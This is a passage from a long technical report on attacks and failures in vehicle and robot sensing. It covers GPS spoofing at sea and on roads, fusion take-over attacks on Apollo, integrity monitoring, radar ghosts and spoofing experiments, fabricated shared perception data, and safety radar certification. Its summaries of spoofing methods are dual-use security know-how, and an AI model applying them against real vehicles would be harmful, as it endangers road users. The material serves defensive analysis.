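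The number of affected ships also depends heavily on how "affected" is defined. Near the Canary Islands, the monthly peak was 7 vessels under the strict rule and 403 when a single anomalous report was enough to count a ship. In the Gulf of Mexico, almost 200 ships appeared to jump due north, south, east or west on 31 December 2024. The researchers consider spoofing the most likely explanation and found the same event in public US data. But corrupted data could also make a ship appear to jump in only one coordinate, so spoofing seems less certain here than in the Black Sea.

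Five of the 31 zones are in the North Sea and the Baltic. Two of these stayed active continuously for at least a week, and another, near Copenhagen, also appears in public Danish data. The study also found sustained spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war. Interference there intensified in June 2025, when an insurer told ships to be on high alert (Forbes-Gearey, *Safety Alert*, 2025). By March 2026 it had disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026).

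Todd Humphreys of the laboratory says that many ships and all built-in aircraft receivers pick up only the original civilian GPS signal. He thinks both sides in the conflict were probably interfering. Gulf states may have accepted disruption to their own traffic to divert incoming drones. If so, many of the affected ships weren't targets, and a ship or a car can be spoofed even if nobody has a reason to attack it.

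Measurements from ships and airliners are of little use for judging conditions among buildings. Drone operators in Helsinki had reported sudden, total loss of satellite positioning, so the city's innovation company, Forum Virium Helsinki, put cheap solar-powered sensors on tall structures in the centre and collected data from April to November 2025. Air Freight News' *Helsinki pilot confirms gaps in drone navigation safety* (2026) reports that the results confirmed significant concerns about interference at low altitude. It gives no rates, so we can't tell from it how often a drone would lose its position. The team is still investigating whether buildings shield the lower airspace further inland from jamming. If they do, a drone could lose its position as it climbs above the roofs.

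### How an automated car finds its position

KENOTOM's *NAVISP-EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (2026), a study for the European Space Agency (ESA), distinguishes several levels of dependence on satellite positioning among car functions. Anti-lock brakes don't need the car's position. Warnings before sharp bends work better with it but can work without it. Automated lane keeping and robotaxis depend on it for safety, because the software must determine which lane the car is in and whether it is still inside the area where it is approved to drive itself.

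Such cars usually combine three sources of position data. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which software adds up into a position many times a second. These sensors need no outside signal, but their errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds, so an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 m after 30. The satellite receiver supplies an absolute position that limits this drift. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the shape of the surroundings, which the software matches to a stored map. The match can be accurate to centimetres among buildings and kerbs but is less certain on an open road with few features.

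KENOTOM describes three ways to combine satellite positioning with inertial sensors. Loose coupling feeds the receiver's computed position into a Kalman filter, which is simple but works poorly when few satellites are visible. Tight coupling uses the distance measurement from each satellite separately, so even two or three satellites can correct the inertial sensors' drift. Deep coupling also uses the inertial sensors to help the receiver track weak signals. Closer coupling needs more computing and calibration, and according to KENOTOM, tight coupling that also includes lidar is still mainly a research topic.

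### When a false satellite position outweighs the other sensors

How well sensor fusion protects a car from spoofing depends on how much weight each sensor gets. Engineers long expected fusion to provide this protection because lidar and inertial sensors would contradict a false satellite position. In a simplified example, a car averages its lidar and satellite positions, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the lidar's standard deviation is 0.1 m and the satellite receiver's is 0.3 m, the satellite position gets 10% of the weight, and a false offset of 2 m moves the estimate by 0.2 m. On a stretch with few landmarks, the lidar's standard deviation might rise to 1 m. The satellite position then gets 92% of the weight, and the same offset moves the estimate by 1.8 m, about half the width of a lane.

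Shen, Won and colleagues showed in *Drift with Devil* (2020) that a false satellite position can override correct lidar positions in a production-grade system, the sensor fusion software of Baidu's Apollo driving platform. When sensor noise and matching errors made the software less confident in its estimate, the false position could dominate. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the software treated the correct lidar positions as outliers, and they lost their influence. The researchers called this a take-over. It undermines the usual argument for fusion, that other sensors will compensate when one is wrong.

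In tests on six recordings of real drives, with the best settings for each recording and two minutes to act, the attack produced a positioning error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into oncoming traffic in at least 91.3%. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rate was still above 80%.

These rates don't measure how likely an attack on a passing car is to succeed. The researchers inserted false positions into recorded data and assumed the attacker could stay near the car, follow its true position in real time and control what its receiver calculated. Each of those steps can fail in traffic. The attacker also couldn't choose when the car was vulnerable, because that depended on its other sensors. The study does show that adding sensors is not a sufficient defence if the software can discount the correct ones.

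Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) later tested a promising defence that uses a camera, which most automated cars already have. Their software compared the fused position with the lane markings in the camera images. If the fused estimate moved sideways relative to the map while the camera showed the car still in the middle of its lane, the software raised an alarm and stopped the car within the lane. On recorded drives, it detected every instance of the earlier attack without a false alarm. However, it needs visible markings, and a limited set of recordings can't establish that the false alarm rate is low enough for millions of hours on the road.

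The review *SoK* applies the same reasoning to 121 papers on sensor attacks. A false input causes harm only if it still has an effect after sensor fusion and the later stages of the software, so an attack can succeed against a receiver without harming the car. This makes many laboratory results look less alarming. It also means a manufacturer can't judge the risk from the receiver alone, because the same false position may be harmless in one car and dangerous in another.

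### Integrity monitoring

Aviation dealt with untrustworthy satellite positions decades before cars did. It adopted integrity monitoring, a four-step method in which the receiver calculates how wrong its position could be and warns when the possible error is too large.

A receiver can use spare satellites to check for faulty measurements. A position fix requires four satellites, but with only four, some position will nearly always fit the measurements perfectly, even if one measurement is wrong. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect an inconsistency, and a sixth lets it identify the satellite responsible.

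The receiver then tests whether the measurements agree. It finds the position that fits them best and calculates the residuals, the differences between the measured distances and those that the position implies. It divides each residual r by the expected standard deviation σ of that measurement and adds up the squares:

T = Σ (r/σ)²

With seven satellites and normal errors, T averages 3, the number of satellites beyond the necessary four. It exceeds 25.9 only once in 100,000 tests, so a designer who accepts that false alarm rate would set the threshold at 25.9. Suppose σ is 1 m and a reflection makes one distance 10 m too long. For a satellite in a typical position, T rises to about 46 and the test fails. A 4 m error raises T to only about 10, and the test usually passes.

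Because errors of that size get through, the receiver next calculates a protection level, a bound on the position error that allows for both random noise and a fault just small enough to escape the test. The bound depends on the quality of the signals and on where the satellites are. If they are all in one part of the sky, a small error in a measured distance can cause a large error in position.

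Finally, the receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error that the application can tolerate. If the protection level is higher, the receiver must declare the position unusable, even if the actual error is tiny. It is dangerous when the protection level is below the alert limit but the true error is above it, because the machine then continues to use a position that it has wrongly classed as safe.

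The bound can be wide. Suppose the position error in one direction follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the acceptable risk of exceeding the bound is one in ten million. The bound must then be 5.33 standard deviations. Even before any allowance for faults, this gives a protection level of 1.6 m for a receiver with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and 5.3 m for one with a standard deviation of 1 m. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane about 3.5 m wide, has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so the standard deviation would have to be below 0.16 m to keep the protection level within that margin. For comparison, a common type of satellite-guided aircraft approach has a horizontal alert limit of 40 m.

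The risk of exceeding the error bound also has to be defined over a period. A receiver that reports ten positions a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a risk of one in ten million applied to each position and the errors were independent, the error would exceed the bound about once every 278 hours of driving. But successive errors are closely related, so engineers have to specify the risk per hour or per manoeuvre and model how long an error lasts.

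Manufacturers more often quote accuracy at 95%, which is a much weaker claim. KENOTOM's example of what cars need is an error of at most 10 cm for 95% of the time, and it concludes that satellites alone don't achieve this, especially with cheap receivers. If the errors followed a bell curve, that target would imply a protection level of only 27 cm. But the target doesn't limit the error in the worst 5% of positions, where accidents would happen.

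### Why reflections and spoofing defeat the calculation

In a city street, many signals arrive only by reflection. KENOTOM describes the resulting errors as biased, meaning they aren't centred on zero, and heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are far more common than a bell curve predicts. If reflections shift the position by 1 m and the standard deviation is still 0.3 m, the chance of exceeding the 1.6 m bound rises from one in ten million to about one in 44.

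Tall buildings also affect the signals from several satellites at once. Simpler forms of integrity monitoring assume that at most one measurement is faulty, so that the receiver can identify it by comparing it with the others. When most of the signals in a narrow street are reflections, the faulty measurements may agree with one another better than with the few good ones, and the receiver may exclude a good satellite. More advanced methods allow for several faults, but they need many satellites and a credible estimate of how often such faults occur together.

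If a spoofer's false signals all correspond to one false position, the measurements agree, the residuals are small, and the test passes. T may even be lower than it was with the real satellites. The receiver then reports a narrow protection level around the wrong position. The one-in-ten-million figure doesn't apply, because it covers only natural errors.

Clumsy spoofing is easier to catch because the false signals may be too strong, make the position jump, or disagree with satellite systems that the attacker hasn't imitated. Comparison with inertial sensors also helps, especially over a period long enough to reveal a slow drift. None of these checks produces a probability that a safety engineer could add to the protection level, because a more capable attacker may avoid them.

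### What signal authentication can stop

In July 2025, Europe's satellite system, Galileo, began an operational service that lets receivers check that its navigation messages are authentic. Each message contains the satellite's orbit and clock data. The satellite adds a short code calculated with a secret key, then releases the key some seconds later. The receiver first checks that the key belongs to a chain that leads back to a digital signature from Galileo. It then recalculates the code and compares it with the one it received earlier. A forger can't calculate the right code until the key is public, and the receiver should reject any code that arrives after that. The receiver needs an independent clock that is roughly right, or it could accept an old message as a new one.

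Authentication stops an attacker from inventing orbit or clock data. It doesn't help against jamming, because a receiver can't authenticate a signal it doesn't receive. It also doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them. The rebroadcast signals pass the check but arrive late, which distorts the measured distances. Reflections of genuine signals cause errors in the same way.

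Old equipment also limits the benefit. The ships that Humphreys describes, which receive only the original GPS signal, can't use Galileo's codes. A car that combines authenticated Galileo signals with unauthenticated GPS needs a rule for what to do when they conflict. Many cars will also rely on correction services, which send data over the internet or by satellite to improve accuracy, and an attacker could falsify that data instead. Some providers have started to add their own authentication. *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (Säger, Mänz and Halft, 2026) mentions one such service from Trimble.

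KENOTOM rates technologies from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system proven in operation. It rates automotive use of Galileo's authentication at 5 to 6, and antennas that detect spoofing from the direction of the signals at 4 to 5. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a single transmitter's signals all come from one place. Checking direction would also work against replay from one transmitter, but KENOTOM says the method still needs field evidence and repeatable calibration.

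### The ESA studies of automated driving

The July study presented by Säger and colleagues was one of two that ESA commissioned in parallel on positioning for automated driving; KENOTOM did the other. It reviewed 49 uses, from adaptive cruise control to robotaxis, and selected 24 that depend on positioning and aren't yet fully mature. For each, it scored the gap on ten aspects of positioning. A score below 0.5 means the gap is negligible, 1.5 to 2.5 means it strongly constrains where the vehicle can operate, and above 2.5 means it blocks the use.

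The study concludes that the main gaps are availability, robustness and verification, "not accuracy alone". Availability means having a usable position everywhere the vehicle is supposed to drive, including tunnels and narrow streets. Robustness means resistance to jamming, spoofing and other interference, and verification means being able to show that the system is safe. Automated valet parking, for example, needs a position accurate to between a centimetre and a few decimetres, often inside a building that satellite signals don't reach, so a more accurate satellite receiver wouldn't help much.

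The scores deserve less weight than this conclusion because they are judgements, not measurements, made by acitoflux, the venture firm where Säger and colleagues work. The presentation ranks economic deployment as a larger obstacle than technical performance, with average scores of 1.86 and 1.57, but both fall in the band for strong constraints. A different grouping could have reversed the order, because verification counts as economic, while availability counts as technical and is averaged with timing, which scored low.

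KENOTOM reached a similar view by listing 38 constraints on positioning for cars. The largest group, with eight, concerns regulation and safety, followed by cybersecurity and software complexity, with six each. It also cites trials in which lidar helped to identify reflected satellite signals. The share of time with a high-precision position rose from about 14% to about 30%, and accuracy in city streets improved to less than a metre. The high-precision mode was still unavailable about 70% of the time, which supports the emphasis on availability.

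Both studies treat the loss of satellite positioning as a normal event that a car must be ready for. KENOTOM proposes a fixed sequence of fallbacks. The car starts with centimetre-level positioning based on corrections from nearby reference stations, moves to less precise corrections when those fail, and ends with dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction alone. The protection level should widen at each step. When the signals return, for example at the end of a tunnel, the software should trust them only after they have been stable for a while and independent checks agree. Otherwise it might accept a false position just when inertial drift has made the car's own estimate least reliable.

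Säger and colleagues also recommend collecting signal-quality data from vehicle fleets to map the places where satellite positioning repeatedly fails. Raymaker and colleagues suggest similar maps for ships. A car could then slow down or rely more on lidar before it entered one of these places, but the map would be of little use against a transmitter that had just started operating.

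## Car radar that reports objects wrongly

Automatic braking in many cars relies on radar to detect what is ahead, including in ordinary cars whose main automation is emergency braking. A car can stop in moving traffic if its radar reports an object that isn't there, or drive into a real object that the radar misses. Design changes that reduce one of these errors tend to increase the other.

### How the radar finds range, speed and angle

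Most car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars, which transmit chirps and compare each echo with the chirp still going out. Newer models work between 76 and 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, give the distance to an object as

d = cf / 2S

where f is the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies and S is the slope, the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. A chirp that rises by 1 GHz in 20 microseconds has a slope of 50 MHz per microsecond. The echo from a car 50 m away comes back a third of a microsecond late, so the frequencies differ by 16.7 MHz.

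The 1 GHz span lets the radar separate objects 15 cm apart, but it also shortens the radar's range. To keep receivers cheap, manufacturers filter out frequency differences above 10 to 20 MHz. With a limit of 15 MHz, the chirp in the example works only up to 45 m. For a range of 150 m, a 20-microsecond chirp can span no more than 300 MHz, which worsens the resolution to 50 cm.

The radar measures speed by comparing the echoes of successive chirps, typically 256 in one frame. An object approaching at 1 m/s moves 20 micrometres between chirps, which shifts the phase of its echo by 3.6 degrees. Over 256 chirps, the radar can separate two speeds that differ by about 0.4 m/s.

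The radar measures an object's angle by comparing the echo's phase at several receiving antennas. If the antennas are 2 mm apart and the object is 30 degrees to one side, the echo travels 1 mm further to each successive antenna, which is a quarter of a wavelength. With eight such antennas, the radar can tell objects apart if they are separated by about 14 degrees. At a distance of 50 m, that is 12 m, or more than three lanes. The radar can locate a single strong object much more precisely than this, but it may report two objects at the same distance and speed as one.

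The software usually estimates the noise around each combination of distance and speed, then sets the detection threshold there to give a chosen false alarm rate. Hunt and colleagues note that this works poorly in heavy clutter (unwanted echoes from the surroundings) or when two objects are close together. For example, a strong echo from a parked truck raises the threshold for the pedestrian beside it.

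### Ghosts, clutter and interference

Guardrails, tunnel walls and the sides of trucks reflect radar much as a mirror reflects light. If a car is 30 m ahead and a guardrail runs 4 m to one side, some of the signal bounces off the guardrail on its way to the car and again on its way back, and the radar reports a second car 31 m away, behind the rail. This ghost target moves at nearly the same speed as the real car, so it doesn't look like noise. On a straight road the software can place it outside the lane and ignore it, but in a bend the same spot may be on the predicted path of the car carrying the radar.

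Signals can also bounce between two vehicles. An echo from a car 20 m ahead may reflect off the front of the car carrying the radar and make the trip again, which produces a ghost at 40 m with twice the closing speed. The software normally groups detections that are close together into objects and discards isolated ones as probable noise or reflections, but a strong ghost can produce enough detections to form a group.

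Stationary objects are difficult for another reason. When a radar-equipped car travels at 30 m/s, a stopped car, a drain cover and a bridge straight ahead all approach it at 30 m/s, so speed can't distinguish them. Many car radars also measure height poorly, and a bridge 5 m above the road is only about 3 degrees above the horizontal at 100 m. Designers have therefore often made the software discount echoes from stationary objects unless the object was moving earlier or a camera confirms it. This prevents braking for bridges, but the software can also discount a broken-down car that was already stopped in the lane when the radar first detected it.

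Other cars' radars add interference. An echo weakens on the way out and again on the way back, while a signal from another radar travels only one way. If two similar radars face each other from 50 m apart, the direct signal is roughly 3,000 times as strong as the echo from a typical car at that distance.

The effect depends on the slopes and start times of the two chirps. If the slopes differ a lot, the chirps cross briefly and the interference raises the noise, which can hide a weak object. If the slopes are the same and the chirps start almost together, the other radar's signal looks like an echo and creates a ghost. This rarely happens by chance, because with the 15 MHz limit above, the chirps must start within 0.3 microseconds of each other. Similar but unequal slopes spread false energy over a range of distances. Existing software can find short bursts of interference in the received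 signal and blank them out, but Hunt and colleagues point out that such methods assume the interference is sporadic and unintentional.

### The braking dilemma

Suppose emergency braking software makes 20 decisions a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a false alarm. A million decisions take 50,000 seconds, so the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 14 hours of driving. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would brake unnecessarily 72,000 times a day. If a driver needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, there would be 72 false alarms for each time it was needed.

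Reducing this to one false braking in 10,000 hours requires a false alarm chance of about 1.4 in a billion. A standard textbook model shows what that costs. For an echo whose strength fluctuates randomly, the chance of detecting the object in a single look is

P_D = P_F^(1/(1 + R))

where P_F is the false alarm chance and R is the ratio of the average echo power to the noise power. For a car with R = 100, moving from one in a million to 1.4 in a billion lowers the detection chance from 87% to 82%. For a pedestrian with R = 20, it falls from 52% to 38%. The stricter threshold therefore does most harm to the people with the least protection.

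Real systems reduce false detections by combining several scans. If random noise causes a false detection in 1% of scans, three in a row occur by chance only once in a million. The two extra scans delay braking by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the errors are independent, but a false object caused by reflections from a guardrail may appear in every scan.

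Braking for a false object is more dangerous the longer it lasts. In a study of false lidar objects, *MirrorGuard* (2026) uses a reaction time of 1.75 seconds for the following driver, which is consistent with measured reactions to unexpected events. With that reaction time, if both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap of at least 52 m when the car ahead brakes to a stop. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² for only one second and then holds its speed, 11 m is enough. Releasing the brakes promptly when the false object disappears therefore removes much of the danger.

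### Investigations of unexpected braking

In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the opening summary, records 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. When NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, the case covered 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the regulator. Tesla's records brought the total to about 25,900 incidents. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries among them.

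According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency found that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. A decline this steep probably reflects a real improvement, although complaints are a poor measure of frequency because owners may stop reporting a familiar problem.

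The case is probably better evidence about cameras than about radar. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, a post by an accessories seller, links the braking to Tesla's switch in 2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The dates fit, but they don't prove that the switch caused the braking, and the 2021 model year includes cars built before it.

In 2015, Honda recalled Acura MDX and RLX cars because their radar-based braking system could mistake metal guardrails and iron fences for obstacles. This could happen even when no part had failed. A later standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards of this kind.

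Regulators must also consider missed detections. A US rule will require new cars to have automatic emergency braking that activates at up to 90 mph. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its risks.

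The speed requirement makes the dilemma harder because stopping from 90 mph at 8 m/s² takes about 100 m, so the software must decide at a distance where a bridge and a stopped car are difficult to tell apart. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it endangers road users. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's objection that the government is meanwhile speeding up the deployment of automated cars that rely on automatic braking. The objection has some merit, although a car built to drive itself usually carries more sensors than one with only emergency braking.

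### Removing radar or keeping it

The main argument for removing radar is that a second sensor creates disagreements that the software has to resolve. Suppose a radar and a camera each miss 2% of obstacles and each produce one false alarm in 100 hours, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.04% of obstacles but brakes falsely every 50 hours. If it brakes only when both report one, false braking almost disappears, but it misses nearly 4%. Fusion software can do better than either rule by weighing the confidence level of each detection. But if the camera is right in nearly every disagreement, a crude radar mostly adds cost and false alarms.

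Supporters of radar reply that cameras make more errors in darkness, fog and glare, which affect radar much less. Radar also measures an object's speed along the line of sight directly within one frame, while a camera has to infer it from changes between images. NHTSA's test results in low light strengthen the case for radar, though they don't show how much of the shortfall a better radar would remove.

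Newer hardware also weakens the case for removing radar. High-resolution imaging radars have many more antennas and can measure an object's shape and height, so they can more easily tell a bridge from a stopped car. The Tesla investigation suggests that software can greatly reduce false braking in a group of cars where most lack radar. But it counted unwanted braking, not missed obstacles, so it doesn't show whether those cars are as safe without radar as with it.

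### Spoofing experiments

Early spoofing experiments gave the attacker large advantages. *Who is in Control?* (2020) assumed roadside attackers who knew the radar's settings but not how the car's perception software worked. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov (2021) made a radar report a car ahead that braked hard or accelerated, with distance and speed changing together as they would for a real car. A cable connected the attacking device to the radar, so the two did not have to be synchronised over the air. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reported a wireless attack on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 GHz that created several moving false objects at chosen angles.

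Three later experiments dropped some of these assumptions. In *mmSpoof*, by Vennam, Jain and colleagues, a device alters the radar's own signal and sends it back. *MadRadar*, by Hunt and colleagues, estimates the radar's settings by listening, then transmits false signals. *TileMask*, by Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), used no transmitter, only small reflective objects disguised as signs on a parked car.

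| Experiment | Assumed access | Radar and movement | Error produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennam and colleagues | Device in the radar's view; settings unknown | 24 GHz development radar on a moving car; device on a tripod | Distance shifted by 30 m and speed by 2 m/s |
| Hunt and colleagues | Transmitter in the radar's view; settings unknown | 1.5 GHz laboratory radar; both cars moving | Real car disappeared and a false one approached |
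| Zhu and colleagues | Objects attached to the target; detection network known | Automotive development radar on a moving car | Frames with the target detected fell from 95% to 7% |

All three experiments measured errors in the radar's output, and none connected the radar to a car's brakes or steering. Attacks on radar combined with other sensors remain rare in the literature.

Vennam and colleagues controlled the false distance closely. In tests with a moving car, the median deviation from the intended distance was 1.8%, or about half a metre for a 30 m shift. In stationary tests, a car 35 m away appeared at 25, 15 or 5 m. A sudden change of that size could plausibly trigger emergency braking, although a tracker designed for smooth motion might reject it. The device could also make the reported distance shrink gradually, as if the car in front were braking.

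Randomising the radar's chirps, a commonly proposed defence against spoofing, gives little protection here because the returned signal carries the same random changes and so still matches what the radar sent. Vennam and colleagues say that changing the slope with every chirp would defeat their device, because its estimate of the radar's settings would always be out of date. That would also make the radar's own processing considerably more complex.

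The device also can't change the direction its signal comes from. It can make the attacker's car appear closer or further away, but it can't make a car in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane. A second radar on another frequency band would provide a further check, since the device affects only one band.

Randomisation worked better against *MadRadar*, preventing precise false objects but not missed detections. The prototype relies on predicting when the next frame will start. Hunt and colleagues shifted each frame of the radar under attack by a random amount with a standard deviation of one microsecond. A shift of one microsecond changes the measured distance of a false object by 150 m, so the object would jump about too much to resemble a car. The attacker could still flood a wide range of distances and speeds with clutter, which raised the detection threshold and hid the real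 car.

The prototype also differed from a real car radar. It operated at 1.5 GHz with a bandwidth of 25 MHz, which gave it a range resolution of about 6 m. In physical trials, 90% of the false objects appeared within 9.7 m of the intended position. The researchers' simulation at realistic settings predicted that 90% would appear within 1.1 m, and they estimated that suitable hardware would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The radar recorded its signals for later processing, so no software could have braked in response to the false objects during the trials.

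In the *TileMask* experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a learned detector by driving toward a parked full-size sedan with the objects attached. They made 40 runs, from 20 m to 2 m away, in four settings. The detector never detected the sedan beyond 8 m, and detected it in 20% of frames at closer range. Even with perfect detection from 8 m and no delay, a car braking at 8 m/s² could stop in time only if it was travelling at about 41 km/h or less. Similar objects hidden in a backpack cut detection of a pedestrian from 89% of frames to 5%.

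The objects worked less reliably when the attacker had designed them for a different network, with success rates of 50% to 72%, compared with 93% in the main road test. The target also remained visible to a camera. Although the learned detector was vulnerable to these objects, a conventional spoofed signal rarely fooled it. The detector still found the real car in 85% of frames because the false signal did not change the car's own reflection pattern.

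### Checking a radar object against other evidence

Plausibility checks look for false objects whose readings break the laws of physics. The simplest compares changes in distance with the measured speed, but Komissarov's false car passed such a test. Another checks whether the signal strengthens as expected when the object gets closer. The strength of the echo from a given car is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its distance, so it should be about 2,400 times as strong at 5 m as at 35 m. Vennam and colleagues' device adjusts its power to imitate this increase, so this check may miss the false object too.

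Shape is harder to imitate because a car 1.8 m wide spans about 20 degrees at 5 m, while the signal from one small device comes from a single direction. An imaging radar can detect the difference. Vennam and colleagues accept that their device could not create a convincing, controllable object for such a radar combined with advanced perception software, but they expect that it could still degrade the system's performance. Engert and colleagues' method checks for similar inconsistencies by comparing the received echo with the one that a detected vehicle should produce, but they developed it to correct a network's errors rather than to detect attacks.

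The most obvious defence against a radar-only attack is to require a camera or lidar to confirm what the radar reports. In thick fog, however, a car that brakes only for objects its camera confirms won't brake for an object that only its radar detects.

A sensor used to check the radar can also be wrong. *MirrorGuard* examined false lidar objects caused by reflections from a board and, unlike the radar experiments, tested how the error affected the driving decision. The planner stopped the car in every attack run and in no others, and a simulated car behind hit it every time. With the study's defence switched on, the car no longer stopped and drove as fast as it did without the attack. The study shows that a false object in one lidar system can cause a collision, but it didn't test a car that could check its lidar against radar.

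Attackers may also target several sensors at once. Geng and colleagues describe later work by Zhu's group that combined existing methods of attacking radar, lidar and cameras in a single object. Checking sensors against each other still makes an attack harder, because one object must produce consistent errors in sensors that work on different principles.

A false object can make a car brake even when it isn't close. *SoK* describes how prediction software can extend the path of a false object moving at medium range until it crosses the car's own path, which makes the planner brake hard. The false object must persist over many frames and move believably. Tracking software can help the attacker by filling gaps between detections, a feature designed to stop real cars from disappearing when an echo is briefly weak.

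### Observations shared between vehicles

A car can also receive data on objects from other vehicles. In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data or lists of detected objects by radio. A car behind a truck can thus receive the position of a pedestrian whom only an oncoming car can detect. The receiving car adds this information to its own measurements.

A car can report objects in the wrong place without any intent to deceive. If the sending car's estimate of its own heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 m away from it shifts by almost 0.9 m. Any error in the sender's satellite position shifts all the objects it reports by the same amount. A delayed message puts a moving car behind its true position, unless the receiver corrects for the delay.

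A dishonest participant can fabricate data. Digital signatures can prove that a message came from an approved vehicle and wasn't altered on the way, but they can't prove that the reported object exists. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested such attacks on shared lidar data in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024). They assumed that the attacker controlled one participating vehicle and could send crafted data to the others. The attacks added false objects or removed real ones in more than 86% of attempts in simulated traffic, and the researchers also carried them out with real vehicles. These errors could cause hard braking or raise the risk of collision.

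One defence compares what several vehicles report about the same space. If one vehicle reports an object where another has measured empty road, the software flags a conflict. In simulation, the defence detected 91.5% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 3%.

That false positive rate is high for routine use. If one in 1,000 of the checked cases were an attack, only about 3% of the alarms would be genuine, and the rest would wrongly flag vehicles that were not attacking. A car that ignored every flagged observation would also miss some real pedestrians. A more cautious response is to slow down until the car's own sensors can check the area.

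The comparison also works only if at least two vehicles can sense the same place. Shared perception is most valuable when only one vehicle can detect a hidden pedestrian, but then no other vehicle can check its report.

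## Radar that stops a robot when a person comes near

A safety radar monitors the floor around an industrial robot and stops the robot when a person comes near. It works independently of the robot's own software, so it can do this even if a neural network plans the robot's movements. A car that brakes for a ghost target may cause a collision behind it, but a robot can usually stop without endangering anyone. Because stopping is a safe response to almost any doubt, the radar is easier to certify as a safety device.

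### Why factories choose radar

Factories often protect people from robots with light curtains (rows of light beams across an entrance), laser scanners or cameras. Schneider and Chevrier point out in *mmWave Radar for Safe Sensing in Industrial Stationary and Mobile Applications* that sunlight and welding arcs can blind all three, and that smoke, wood dust and textile fibres in the air can scatter or block their light. Radar keeps working in these conditions. Its main drawback is coarser resolution. Certified radars detect a whole body but not a hand, so they need more space around the robot.

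Radar can also monitor a whole area, whereas a light curtain detects people only as they cross it. Pilz (2024), a maker of safety equipment, describes a plant where truck drivers had to climb down to reset the light curtains, and the machine could restart with someone still in the area. The plant replaced the light curtains with a radar in each corner of the area.

These radars transmit the same kind of chirps as car radars, but their task is simpler. A car radar passes a list of objects to software that predicts their paths, while a safety radar monitors a fixed zone and gives a yes-or-no output. In the system covered by Leuze's *Original Operating Instructions Sensor LBK SBV* (2025), up to six sensors report to one controller. The robot can move only while the controller keeps an output signal on. The signal turns off if a sensor detects movement in the zone, a self-test finds a fault,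 or the power fails.

Ordinary industrial radar is not suitable for stopping a robot when a person comes near. Banner Engineering, which makes radar sensors for measuring and detecting objects, tells customers not to use radar to detect people for safety purposes.

### What a safety integrity level covers

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, which here means failing to stop the robot when it should. SIL 2 covers rates from one dangerous failure per ten million hours to one per million hours. Leuze's system has a SIL 2 certificate and also meets performance level d, a grade from another machinery standard that covers the same range. Schneider and Chevrier note that mobile robots need at least performance level d for detecting people.

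At the upper limit, a robot that runs for 4,000 hours a year would have an average of one dangerous failure every 250 years, and 10,000 such robots would have 40 a year. A failure injures someone only if a person enters the zone before a self-test or a technician finds the fault.

Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from component failure statistics and the share of faults that self-tests catch. If a radar's components have two dangerous faults per million hours and self-tests catch 90% of them in time, the remaining rate is 0.2 per million hours, which is within SIL 2.

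This calculation leaves out cases where a fully working radar fails to detect a person, for instance because a metal cabinet is in the way. Suppose people enter a zone ten times an hour and the radar misses one entry in 10,000. It then misses a person once every 1,000 hours on average, a thousand times the SIL 2 limit. To stay within the limit, it could miss no more than one entry in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test of about 30 million entries without a miss, which would last nearly ten years at one entry every ten seconds.

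Certification treats faults and detection separately. Nafisi explains in *TI mmWave and IEC 61496-5 Functional Tests* that IEC 61508, the general standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), covers hardware faults and design errors, while IEC 61496-5 covers radar performance. Texas Instruments, the chip maker that published Nafisi's tests, has a SIL 2 hardware certificate for its radar chip, but the certificate doesn't show whether a finished product will detect a crouching worker.

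A second radar can help with both problems if it is mounted elsewhere. Schneider and Chevrier, who also write for Texas Instruments, note that two separate sensors share the fewest causes of failure but cost the most. Two chips in one housing are cheaper to install, but they depend on the same power supply and have nearly the same blind spots.

### Testing with a person who stands still

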